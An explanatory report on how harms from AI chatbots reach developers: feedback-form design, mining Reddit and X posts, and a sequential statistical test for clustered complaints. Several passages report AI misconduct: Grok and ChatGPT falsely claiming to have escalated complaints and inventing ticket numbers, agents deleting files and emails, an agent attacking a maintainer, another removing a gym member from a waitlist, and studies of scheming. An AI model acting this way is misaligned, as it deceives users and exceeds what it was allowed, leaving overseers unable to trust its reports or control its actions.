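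Few people use these forms. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports a nine-week study of a coding assistant called Cider Chat, in which 372 users had about 6,300 conversations and clicked thumbs up or thumbs down in about 120 of them (2%). People also rarely tell the chatbot what it got wrong. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which fewer than 4% contained any feedback. Much of that feedback was as vague as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

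### Forty products, 24 raters and 13 testers

Frik and colleagues began with 40 products that have generative AI features, from ChatGPT and Claude to Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. Eight of them, including one of eBay's own, had no dedicated way to give feedback as of March 2025. For the other 32, the researchers recorded details such as where the form starts, which complaints it lists, and whether users can withdraw a report. Many companies had only slightly adapted a general form for bugs or customer satisfaction.

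Next, 24 eBay employees rated 12 of the products on 11 heuristics, or rules of thumb for judging an interface. The raters included designers, engineers, and legal and privacy specialists. One heuristic covers how easily users can see where to start, and another covers whether they can report bias, offensive content and other harms. Each employee rated three products on a four-point scale with no neutral option, so each product had about six raters. Neither the dedicated AI tools nor the shopping features did better overall.

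The researchers then built a clickable prototype and tested it with 13 eBay users in the United States, in video calls of about an hour. Each tester watched a clip of an eBay AI feature and imagined that it had gone wrong, as described in one of ten scenarios. In some scenarios, the output was biased, inaccurate or offensive. The tester then showed how they would tell eBay about the problem while thinking aloud.

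### Where people look when the harm is serious

Testers readily used the thumbs when the imagined answer was merely unhelpful or irrelevant. When it was potentially harmful, or the problem seemed technical, some skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report the problem or contact customer support. Some wanted to tell the chatbot itself, because they assumed it would discuss the problem with them in more depth.

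Testers who took the thumbs for a simple vote, with no form behind them, were especially likely to look elsewhere. This is understandable, since a thumbs-down seems to express only dislike, and someone who has just read something dangerous wants to do more. Their behaviour gives developers another reason not to rely on votes. Unlike the ChatGPT users who probably approved of replies that harmed them, the eBay testers recognised the harm and wanted to report it, but a company that counted only votes could still have missed them.

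Complaining to the chatbot is the riskiest of these routes, because the chatbot may falsely claim to have passed the complaint on, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks. A developer could give its chatbot a way to file reports. Otherwise, the chatbot should tell users that it cannot pass on complaints and link to the form.

This finding comes from very few people. The study had 13 testers and ten scenarios, so only one or two people started with each scenario, although some tried others when there was time. Frik and colleagues write that "some" testers looked elsewhere but give no count. Still, adding a second way into the form takes little work, so a company can reasonably do it without waiting for a larger study.

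### Faults in the existing forms

Every form that offered a list of complaints included the quality of the output, such as its relevance or accuracy. Only some lists included harm, bias or offensive content, and some of those showed these options only after the user chose a broader category. Frik and colleagues point out that without such options, people may not realise the company wants to hear about these problems.

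Some forms offered "Other" or "Something else" but no text box. This fault matters most for non-standard feedback, because the developer learns that something unexpected happened but not what it was. eBay's raters thought such a form could discourage even people who would not have chosen "Other", because it suggests that the company wants only predictable answers.

Several products had a "Report" option separate from the feedback form, sometimes with no explanation of what it was for. Legal complaints usually took longer to submit, with more steps and far too much text, some of it about the company's other products. So making a serious complaint could take more work than saying you disliked the chatbot's tone.

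Many people would not have found the form. On some websites the thumbs appeared only when the user moved the pointer over the answer, and some mobile apps required a long press. A few products accepted feedback on the web but not in the app. Some testers never noticed the thumbs when the researchers placed them on top of a generated image.

Most products did not explain who would see the feedback, what the company would use it for, or what other data it would collect at the same time. Privacy notices, where they existed, usually appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, when the company might already have received the vote. Most links to further information led to product-wide policies, which rarely explained what happens to feedback.

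### The recommended form, step by step

The recommended form starts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons directly below the AI's output, always visible, with a bold label such as "Share feedback". Testers read down the screen and noticed the thumbs more quickly there than above the answer. Most of the alternatives the researchers tried did worse. One tester complained that a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". A flag next to the thumbs confused people, who could not tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. Frik and colleagues therefore suggest putting the flag in a menu, labelled "Report a problem", where some testers with serious scenarios had looked for it.

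This again creates two routes, but a user who picks the ordinary form by mistake can still use it to report harm.

Clicking the thumbs-down opens a list of six to eight categories, ending with "Other", and the user can choose several. In tests, people who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate", and they took "Unsafe" to mean physical danger rather than, say, online harassment. The researchers therefore recommend replacing these overlapping options with "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". Testers also doubted that they could judge whether something broke the law, so the researchers recommend the option "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue".

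Broader categories are easier for users, but the company can no longer count biased answers separately from rude ones without reading the comments. Frik and colleagues also advise companies to remove or reword categories that people rarely use, except those about harm. The exception is sensible because dropping the harm category after a year with few reports would make the next serious failure harder to report.

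Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a design guide from Amazon Web Services, describes a similar form, with checkboxes and an optional text field after a thumbs-down. Each product team decides what the form contains, so a team can follow the guide and still omit a category for harm. This may partly explain why the categories vary so much between products.

A medium-sized text box below the categories is labeled "Do you have any additional comments? (Optional)". An earlier label asked for "other feedback", and some testers thought the box was only for problems missing from the list. Every field is optional because users who think they have to explain themselves may leave without sending even their vote.

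A short notice next to the submit button links to a page specifically about feedback. That page explains who can see the report, how the company will use it and whether anyone may contact the user. Many testers already expected to send the AI's answer and the conversation that led to it, but only two mentioned other data, such as their location or purchase history. The researchers recommend asking for a screenshot only when the session records lack the detail to show what went wrong.

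Most testers were not very concerned about privacy, and some wanted eBay to have their user ID so that it could contact them. But they were thinking about shopping, and someone who has told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may be much less willing to send the conversation. Even on eBay, one tester was unhappy about including a session record, partly because it was unclear how far back it went. A general-purpose chatbot could let users choose to send either the last exchange or the whole conversation, though the last exchange alone would often be useless for a problem that had built up over weeks.

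After the user sends the form, the thumb fills with colour and a short thank-you message appears. She then has five to ten seconds to take the report back. The message can link to customer support for people who need help. Under the guidelines, companies should not promise a personal reply.

The guidelines give the least detail about what happens after a user submits a report. The categories let a company sort reports, which testers thought would help the right people receive them. Frik and colleagues suggest redirecting legal complaints to a dedicated reporting page and adding a separate channel for particularly serious problems. They do not say who should read a report of harm or how soon, and even a report as detailed as Brooks's can get stuck at customer support.

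### A dangerous answer about a car seat

Suppose a woman is shopping for a second-hand car seat for her grandson. The seller mentions that the seat was in a serious crash, so she asks the shop's AI assistant whether it is still safe. The assistant says it is, as long as she sees no cracks. She knows that a crash can weaken a seat without leaving visible damage, and she wants to warn the company.

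The shop's form has several of the faults the researchers found in different products. On her phone, she sees no feedback button. In the menu she finds "Report", which opens a long page about legal complaints. She goes back and discovers by accident that holding her finger on the answer brings up "Downvote". The form then offers her "Irrelevant", "Inaccurate", "Being lazy" and "Other". She taps "Other", expecting a box where she can explain, but the form sends her choice and closes. Nothing on the screen confirms that the company received it.

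With the recommended form, she sees the thumbs below the answer. If she thinks they are only for voting, she can use "Report a problem" in the menu instead. She presses the thumbs-down, chooses the categories for inaccurate and harmful answers, and writes a sentence about the crash. She reads in the notice that the company will receive the conversation. When she sends the form, the thumb fills in.

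| | Poor form | Recommended form |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Other | Inaccurate, harmful |
| Explanation | None | "It told me a crashed car seat is safe" |
| Conversation | She cannot tell whether the company receives it | Her question, the answer and what came before |
| What staff can do | Add one to the count of downvotes | Ask similar questions and see how often the assistant gives this answer |

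The second report is nearly a bug report, since it describes a specific answer that someone can check against safety advice. But neither form would have helped if she had not known that a crash can damage a car seat, and she might then have given the answer a thumbs-up.

The recommended form would be less useful to the sister in the earlier example, who cannot click on the assistant's replies to her brother. If he came to doubt the assistant himself, he would still have to attach his complaint to one of thousands of replies. Frik and colleagues found that forms rarely accepted feedback about an entire chat. Microsoft's *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* likewise advises designers to collect feedback on each item the system produces.

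The eBay guidelines allow feedback on a whole feature, such as a shopping assistant. That is too broad for the brother, whose problem is with months of his own conversations. Users of a general-purpose chatbot need a way to report one conversation, or several, as a whole.

### What ChatGPT's interface encourages

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) argue in *Constraining Participation* that ChatGPT's feedback interface encourages short, individual comments about performance and discourages users from discussing problems together. In May 2023 they surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, recruited mainly to learn about people who had given feedback. In this group, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, but only 29% had written a comment.

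The 152 people who had written comments gave their reasons for writing their most recent comment. Cooper and Zafiroglu counted each reason once and gave extra weight to each person's main reason. A wish to contribute to AI development scored 159, reporting a technical problem 74, and social or ethical concerns 32, the lowest of the named reasons.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it invited people to describe new risks in a free-form questionnaire and offered prizes of $500 in credits for its services. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, the company then moved towards buttons and fixed categories, which produce feedback that is easier to use in training.

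The survey is weak evidence that the interface caused people to focus on performance. ChatGPT's form already had a checkbox for harmful answers in May 2023, so a missing category cannot explain why so few people raised such concerns. The respondents were mostly young, and the most common uses they reported were answering specific questions and generating text. They may have seen many wrong answers and few harmful ones. Judging whether they left harmful answers unreported would require knowing how many they saw.

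The criticism about discussion is stronger because it doesn't depend on the survey. If the users who tested Twitter's image cropping had only clicked a thumbs-down, nobody else would have seen their pictures, and Twitter would have received scattered complaints about individual crops. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a platform where users can investigate possible harms from image generators, discuss them together and report what they find. A company could offer something similar alongside its form, although many people would not want to discuss a private conversation with strangers.

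Of the 152 people in the survey who had written comments, 17 (11%) said they had received a follow-up from OpenAI, and 15 of those were satisfied with it. Figures on how often people hear back are rare, but these are based on people's recollections from 2023 and may not describe OpenAI's practice today.

### Would the new form catch failures sooner?

Nobody has yet measured how many people would report a problem in ordinary life. The eBay study's sessions cannot show this, because the 13 testers knew that the researchers wanted them to report one. The testers were also between 36 and 70 years old, and more than half had used eBay for over 15 years. Five of the 13 used its AI features less than once a year.

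eBay's involvement is another reason for caution. Its employees did all the ratings, and four of the 12 products they rated were eBay's own. The company also funded the research and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information. However, the researchers from outside eBay planned, ran and analysed the user tests, which makes it less likely that the company influenced what the testers said about the prototype.

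Another study provides some evidence that a better interface improves user feedback. Sharma and colleagues had 20 people complete tasks with ordinary ChatGPT and with a version that included six aids for giving feedback. With the aids, people gave better feedback and gave it more often. But they were trying to improve the chatbot's work on their own tasks, which benefits them more immediately than reporting a failure to the developer does.

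A company could test the new form by giving it to half of its users, leaving the others with the old one, and counting the reports of harm that staff confirm. It would need a lot of conversations. Suppose that the old form produces 2 confirmed reports per 100,000 conversations and the new one produces 4. After 100,000 conversations with each form, the company would have about two reports against four, which could easily be chance. After a million with each, it would have about 20 against 40. The standard error of the difference is

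√(20 + 40) ≈ 7.7

so a difference of 20 is about 2.6 standard errors and unlikely to be chance.

eBay plans to use a version of the prototype for its AI features, so it may be able to run such a test. It should also record how long each report takes to reach someone who can change the feature. If the new form doubles the number of reports but they then wait three weeks for a reader, the company may not learn of the failure any sooner.

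## Reading public posts for unreported harms

Many people who have a bad experience with an AI product never tell the developer and instead describe it on a forum, where strangers may offer advice or sympathy. In 2026, two research teams used language models to search such posts in bulk, one on Reddit and the other on X. This method is inexpensive and reaches people whom even a better feedback form would miss, but the researchers had to judge each case only from what its author chose to write.

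### How Rowe and colleagues sorted 5.7 million posts

In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues studied posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in 1,000 subreddits, the forums that make up Reddit. Rowe is at the University of Edinburgh, and her co-authors work at Google. They used a small Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, at every stage. The computing cost about $3,500, or roughly 60 cents per thousand posts.

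To build a filter for the first stage, the researchers labelled 124 posts by hand and used them to refine a prompt for the model to judge whether a post described harm from AI. They tried the prompt on a sample from all active subreddits and chose the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of harm posts. After refining the prompt on another 310 labelled posts, they ran the filter on 5,754,505 posts and kept 574,761. They left out posts under 50 words and all comments. A hypothetical harm counted only if the poster expressed real distress about it, such as dread.

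The model then labelled each remaining post on six points, including who was harmed, who was using the AI, and how serious the author thought the harm was. It used these labels and the original text to write a summary of two or three sentences. Two researchers checked 100 summaries and judged that 93% described a harm that was in the post and 96% included the post's main harm.

The model then extracted about five short phrases from each summary, such as "API token leaks". People describe the same problem in different words, so the model merged these phrases in batches of 200, over repeated rounds, until about 43,000 remained. The researchers ranked them by how many posts they came from and gave the 20,000 most common to the model in a single prompt, without any existing list of AI harms. The model arranged them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories and wrote a definition for each.

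Finally, the model went back to the full text of each post and assigned every subcategory that described a core part of the post, provided its confidence was at least 70%. Two people checked the labels on 60 posts and found 89% of them correct. They agreed only 72% of the time before discussing their differences, so the boundaries between categories are not sharp.

In one post, for example, the author came back to the computer to find that an AI agent had deleted the entire home directory. The filter keeps this post, and the summary records that the author was both the user and the person harmed. The model might extract the phrase "unauthorised file deletion" and merge it with similar phrases from other posts, such as "agent wiped my files". It then assigns the post to "Runaway Autonomous Agent Actions and Infinite Loops".

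The ranking step makes new harms harder to find early. It discards the 23,000 or so least common concepts, which are likely to include any problem that only a dozen people have noticed.

### How many harm posts the filter missed

Rowe and colleagues report that the filter had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. Precision is the share of flagged posts that describe AI harm, and recall is the share of all harm posts that the filter flags. Both figures come from a check of 50 flagged and 50 rejected posts. But the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it kept in the full collection, so a missed post in the sample represents many more posts than a flagged one.

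The published figures imply that 35 of the 50 flagged posts and one of the 50 rejected posts described AI harm. The reweighting below is this report's own calculation.

| | Flagged | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Posts checked | 50 | 50 |
| Harm posts among them | 35 (70%) | 1 (2%) |
| Posts in the full collection | 574,761 | 5,179,744 |
| Estimated harm posts in the full collection | 402,000 | 104,000 |

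In the sample, recall is 35/36, or 97%. In the full collection it is

402,000 / (402,000 + 104,000) ≈ 80%

This estimate depends on a single missed post. With one miss in 50 rejected posts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of harm posts among all rejected posts is about 0.05% to 10.7%. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 99%, even if the precision estimate is exactly right. Checking more rejected posts would narrow this range. For example, finding 20 harm posts in 1,000 would narrow it to about 72% to 86%.

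A filter that misses a fifth of the posts is more likely to miss those that describe an unfamiliar problem in unfamiliar words, which are the posts a developer would most want to see. The omissions would do little damage if the filter missed every kind of harm equally often.

If precision is 70%, about 172,000 of the flagged posts do not describe AI harm. Rowe and colleagues expected the assignment stage to remove this noise, but only 21,629 posts ended up in "Other". Many of the remaining irrelevant posts are probably in "User Frustration and Dissatisfaction", the largest category, which covers 45% of the dataset. A label such as "Low-Severity Annoyances" can be accurate for a post that reports no harm.

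### What the posts add to an expert list

Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk taxonomy, which experts built from existing research. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 subdomains, partly covered eight and missed three: the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Some posts mentioned these three subjects, but too few to form a category. This is unsurprising, since over 70% of the posts describe harm to the person posting, and people can rarely trace climate change or shifts in power to a particular chatbot.

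Rowe and colleagues also list four kinds of harm that they say the MIT taxonomy lacks. Based on their own table matching the two taxonomies, this claim seems too strong for three of the four.

| Harm described on Reddit | Posts in the closest subcategory | Where their table places that subcategory in the MIT taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair pay and management by algorithms in gig work | 34,023 | Unequal performance across groups; inequality and job quality |
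| Use of people's data for training without consent | 8,091 | Devaluation of human effort |
| Employers adopting AI before it works well enough | 12,017 | Competitive dynamics (partial match) |
| Grief when a company discontinues an AI companion | 8,477 | Nowhere |

For the first three, Reddit mostly adds detail, which is still useful to someone who has to fix a product. A delivery company could not learn from a heading such as "inequality" that its app had sent a driver an order at 2.45 pm with a pickup deadline of 2.43 pm and then marked him late. Workers also described managers who did not know what AI could do but ordered them to use it, leaving them to correct its output.

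Grief is the clearest addition, since Rowe and colleagues found no equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. It would also be hard to report as a fault, because a developer that replaces an old model with a better one doesn't see that as a malfunction.

### Runaway agents and discontinued companions

Posts about runaway agents rose steeply in early 2026, when more people began to use software that acts on their behalf, such as OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. The subcategory contains 8,933 posts over the 18 months. Most authors describe actions they had not approved or could not stop in time. In one post, a coding agent ran into an installation error that contained a malicious command. The agent ran the command to try to fix the error and gave a hacker access to the user's computer.

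Some of this growth may come from how the researchers chose the subreddits. They selected forums with a high share of harm posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study. A forum for a new agent that was causing problems would therefore qualify easily, while one whose members had complained throughout 2025 but less often since might not. This tends to make the number of harm posts rise towards the end of the period, and it could particularly inflate the figures for products launched in 2026.

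Posts about discontinued companions, by contrast, spiked sharply in certain weeks. The largest spikes came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Smaller ones followed changes at Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, which restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and phased out older models the next spring. This finding is more reliable because the choice of subreddits cannot easily explain a spike in the middle of the period.

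Some users mourned a companion. Others said they did not want an AI friend but missed GPT-4o's tone and thought they should be able to choose it. A developer still has to decide how to respond to such posts, since GPT-4o's flattery had also drawn complaints in 2025. Advance notice, a gradual shutdown and a way to save old conversations would help grieving users without keeping the model in service.

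Rowe and colleagues say that the effect of these changes was visible in their data within days. The posts do carry those dates, but the analysis was done in August 2026, a year after the first spike. OpenAI also would not have needed it in August 2025, when the public reaction was strong enough for the company to bring GPT-4o back temporarily. A better test would be to run the pipeline live and see whether it finds a problem the developer has not yet heard about.

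### Screenshots of misbehaving AI on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for a narrower kind of failure, scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer intends. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only contrary to those intentions, such as an agent deleting files it had been told to leave alone. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the study.

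They collected posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap model removed obviously irrelevant posts, then a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and images in the rest and scored the evidence from 0 to 9.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
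| Posts that passed the first model | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest passing score. A 5 means that scheming or something like it explains the behaviour better than an ordinary mistake does, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility.

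In one case, Grok told a user for months that human teams were reviewing his proposed edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. It invented ticket numbers and promised answers within 48 to 72 hours, although it had no access to any such system. This closely resembles what ChatGPT told Allan Brooks about escalating his complaint.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first model rose by a factor of only 1.7 and negative posts about AI in general by a factor of 1.3, so a general increase in complaining cannot explain the trend. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the models became more likely to misbehave, more people used agents, or users became better at documenting what they saw.

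Even a low rate of scoring errors could also distort the total. If the stronger model wrongly passed only one post in 500, more than 360 of the 895 passing posts would be false positives. The researchers tested the model on 52 posts and found that it agreed with the human consensus at least as well as the two human reviewers agreed with each other. This is reassuring about its general judgement, but a test of 52 posts would miss errors that rare at least 90% of the time (0.998⁵² ≈ 0.90).

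Screenshots are also hard to trust because anyone can edit them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard shared conversation links as reliable because users cannot alter them, but agents often work outside the chat services that produce such links. The scoring model is prompted to penalise jokes, advertisements and implausible evidence, but it cannot detect a careful forgery this way. Even a genuine screenshot may omit the instruction that explains the AI's behaviour. Several of the published examples also rely on the AI's admission that it had deceived the user, which is as weak as evidence here as in the complaints about Claude.

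The strongest case had evidence beyond a screenshot. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, then published a blog post attacking the maintainer who rejected the code. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released the instructions he had given it. This was the only incident to score 8, and none scored 9.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, catalogues 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It rates each case on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and what it did to hide this. METR found elements of both in 25 cases, but none in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence in its logs. The catalogue is too small to measure monthly trends, but it shows more clearly how serious the individual cases are.

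The Centre now runs its search continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory. It has recorded 1,664 incidents so far in 2026, including 306 in July, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases. In one case, an agent removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular class to get its user a place, apparently without the user's knowledge.

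### Who posts, and who copies whom

Mining public posts can reach people whom a feedback form leaves out. For example, a woman worried about her brother's conversations with an assistant can write about them on Reddit without access to his account. Rowe and colleagues included a forum for people recovering from AI-related psychosis in their starting list. Their filter could keep her post, and the model could record that the person harmed was someone other than the poster.

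The X study would probably reject her post because it has no transcript, and the study's prompt gives any such post a score of 0. The prompt also instructs the model not to treat a post as credible evidence of scheming if the author seems paranoid or conspiratorial, so her brother's own posts would probably be rejected too. These rules make sense in a study of scheming, but a company that copied the prompt to look for harm in general would exclude people like Brooks.

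Reddit and X users do not represent everyone who uses AI. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, while X attracts technology professionals. Programmers notice when an agent changes its own permissions and know how to prove it, but a nurse may not notice that an AI summary left out an allergy. Even if she does, confidentiality rules may stop her from posting about it. So a harm may be common or serious even if few people post about it. Post counts also cannot give a rate of harm, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how many conversations took place.

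Repeated posts about the same event make the counts harder to interpret. In the X study, 112 of the 895 passing posts described the same event, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails. The researchers merged these into one incident. However, they counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although two appear to repeat earlier reports and another is a round-up of several cases. Rowe and colleagues describe no step for merging posts about the same event, so their figures are counts of posts rather than of distinct failures.

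Publicity can also lead people to report genuine events they would otherwise have ignored. In July 2026, newspapers reported that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked a start-up, which may have encouraged users to post about their own agents. Even if all these posts are true, they can make it look as if agents misbehave more than they did in June. Other posts may not be honest. One post that Rowe and colleagues quote as a privacy concern mostly praises an AI shopping tool and could well be an advertisement.

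Uncertain reports can seem more certain as others repeat them. A summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, says the X study documented nearly 700 real-world cases. It does not mention that about three quarters of them only just met the study's threshold for inclusion.

### Consent and follow-up

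People who post publicly expect strangers to read their posts, but may not expect researchers to put them in a dataset. Rowe and colleagues accept that public availability is not consent. They paraphrased every post they quote, used a service that does not train models on the text, and plan to release summaries instead of the original posts. One poster had written that she was "horrified" to learn that an AI company was training on the forum's posts, and she might object to another AI model reading hers even with these precautions. Another poster had used a chatbot as a therapist and was terrified that the conversations would leak.

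Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames before analysis and reasoned that people who post such screenshots want others to examine them. But their paper prints each example's identification number, which leads back to the post and its author. This lets readers check the evidence, which a paraphrase would not. Printing the number seems reasonable for a programmer who wants to publicize that an agent deleted his files, but not for someone describing a breakdown. Researchers could ask permission before identifying a post, since they quote only a few dozen.

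Asking would also help establish the facts. One Reddit user wrote that a coding agent had begun discussing a stranger's project, including its access keys and internal web addresses. As with the stranger's tax summary, the developer would first need to check whether the project was real, but the published version omits even the product's name.

A developer that finds such a post can reply to the author and ask for a session ID, as Anthropic did with people who complained of unfinished tasks. If the author does not answer, the developer can still use the post to decide what to search for in its logs. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reports that the observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves. Companies can measure how often agents ignored a command to stop across all sessions where a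 user gave one, including sessions that users never posted about.

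## When separate reports show a pattern: a statistical test

One person's report that an AI system treated her badly proves little, since every large system sometimes fails. If many such reports come from the same kind of user, the system may have a fault that particularly affects those users, but some clustering happens by chance. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), Dai, Gradu and colleagues propose a statistical test for distinguishing such a fault from chance. The test runs as reports arrive and raises an alarm when one group files far more than its share.

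The test is part of a broader proposal in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) to let anyone affected by a particular AI system report an experience. An administrator would combine the reports over time and act when they reveal a problem. The paper contrasts two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai and her colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from patterns in these complaints, although academics have found worrying patterns. Two federal health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) and use it to look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. They have found several.

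### Checking after every report

Suppose that a group makes up a share m of a system's users and, in the long run, files a share r of the reports. If everyone were equally likely to suffer harm and to report it, r would equal m. The administrator allows for some difference by choosing a tolerance factor b, and the null hypothesis, the claim the test tries to reject, is

r ≤ b·m

If the group makes up 10% of users and b is 1.5, the test checks whether the group's true share of reports is above 15%.

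An ordinary test is run once, on a number of reports fixed in advance. With a 5% significance level, it raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. But an administrator who wants to learn of harm early will check after every report and stop at the first significant result. Each check is another opportunity for a false alarm, so the overall rate can exceed 5%.

Suppose r is exactly 15%, so the null hypothesis is true, and she raises an alarm whenever the probability of getting a count at least as high as the current one by chance is 5% or less. She would raise an alarm if the first two reports both came from the group, or if three of the first six did. By the 18th report, the probability that she has raised at least one false alarm is about 11%. If she continues indefinitely, she is certain to raise one.

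### Betting against the null hypothesis

The version of the test that Dai and colleagues favour works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from the group. The size of her bet, λ, lies between 0 and 1. Each report multiplies her money by

1 + λ(1 − b·m) if it comes from the group

1 − λ·b·m if it comes from anyone else

In the example, b·m is 0.15. If she bets λ = 1, a report from the group multiplies her money by 1.85 and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. When r is exactly 15%, the average multiplier is

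0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1

so she neither gains nor loses on average, and if r is lower she loses.

A gambler who cannot gain on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. If her chance were better, she could stop at $20 and come out ahead on average. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however often she checks her money. An administrator who raises an alarm only when the money reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

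Now suppose that the group really files 30% of the reports. The bet that makes the gambler's money grow fastest is

λ = (r − b·m) / (b·m × (1 − b·m)) = 0.15 / 0.1275 ≈ 1.18

which is above the limit, so she bets 1. Because the multipliers compound, the growth rate per report is the average of their logarithms:

g = 0.3 × ln 1.85 + 0.7 × ln 0.85 ≈ 0.0708

She reaches $20 after roughly

ln 20 / 0.0708 ≈ 42 reports

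If the administrator watches 20 groups, each one is another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% equally among them. Each group gets 0.25%, so the gambler now needs $400:

ln 400 / 0.0708 ≈ 85 reports

Dai and her co-authors also give a growth rate formula that omits the limit on λ. It gives 0.0720 per report, which leaves the first figure at about 42 and lowers the second to about 83.

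Watching more groups delays the alarm only a little, because the money grows exponentially. With 1,000 groups, the alarm would come after about 140 reports. The size of the group matters much more. A group that makes up 1% of users and files 3% of reports is also overrepresented by a factor of three, but an administrator watching only that group would need about 500 reports.

These figures are rough averages. If 13 of the first 42 reports come from the group, the gambler has about $27, but if only 12 do, she has about $12 and the administrator keeps waiting. An alarm after 25 reports or after 70 would not be unusual. The calculation also assumes that the gambler knows r and can choose the best bet from the start. The real test starts with a smaller bet and adjusts it after each report, so it usually takes longer.

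### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

COVID-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. To see how soon their test would have found this, Dai and colleagues applied it to VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. National figures gave the shares of vaccinated people by age and by sex separately, so the researchers multiplied the two to estimate each group's share. They accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm across all groups.

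| Tolerance factor b | Alarm for men aged 18–29 | Alarm for boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 reports (23 March 2021) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3.0 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

The test found the older group first, as one would expect, since 12- to 15-year-olds became eligible for a vaccine only in May.

They also compared the betting test with two simpler ones, which count the group's reports and raise an alarm when the count exceeds a rising threshold. They shuffled the reports into 100 random orders and set b to 2. Within 100 reports, the betting test raised an alarm in about 80 of the orders, and a counting test with an equally strict guarantee did so in about 20. The other counting test raised an alarm in all 100 orders, but its guarantee is only approximate, and they had to prevent it from raising an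 alarm before the 25th report.

The results suggest that the test could have identified young men as the affected group from a few dozen reports. Doctors had first noticed the myocarditis through individual cases, and the earliest database analysis that Dai and her co-authors found did not separate people by age and sex. But Dai and her co-authors had set the test to look for myocarditis. They suggest that the case studies of early 2021 would have given an administrator the idea to do the same, so someone still had to notice the illness before the test could show who was getting it.

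An alarm also doesn't show that the vaccine caused the illness. If young men are more prone to a condition, they will file more than their share of reports about it even after a harmless vaccine. Vaccine monitoring usually accounts for this by comparing reports with the historical rate of the condition, sometimes group by group. The betting test could use such a baseline too, but the researchers' reasoning about reporting rates would then need new analysis.

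### Simulated complaints about mortgages

In 2021 the journalists Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner found large racial disparities in American mortgage approvals for 2019, even among applicants in similar financial positions. For their mortgage experiment, Dai and colleagues used about 183,000 applications that three of the largest lenders had refused. They had no real complaints, so they simulated which applicants would complain. They divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and wanted to detect harm in the form of refusals despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio.

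Many simulated complaints therefore came from people who had not suffered that harm. In one scenario, applicants with healthy finances complained 90% of the time and those in the worst position 10% of the time. Another scenario reversed these rates, and in a third everyone complained. The table shows the betting test's results, averaged over 100 random orders. "True risk" is the rate of harm in the first group to trigger an alarm, divided by the average rate.

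| Who complains most | Reports to alarm, b = 1.2 | True risk | Reports to alarm, b = 1.8 | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

For the slowest combination, one of the 100 runs had not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports. A small increase in tolerance can therefore greatly delay the alarm. Dai and her co-authors recommend starting with a low b and raising it later, which the mathematics of the test allows.

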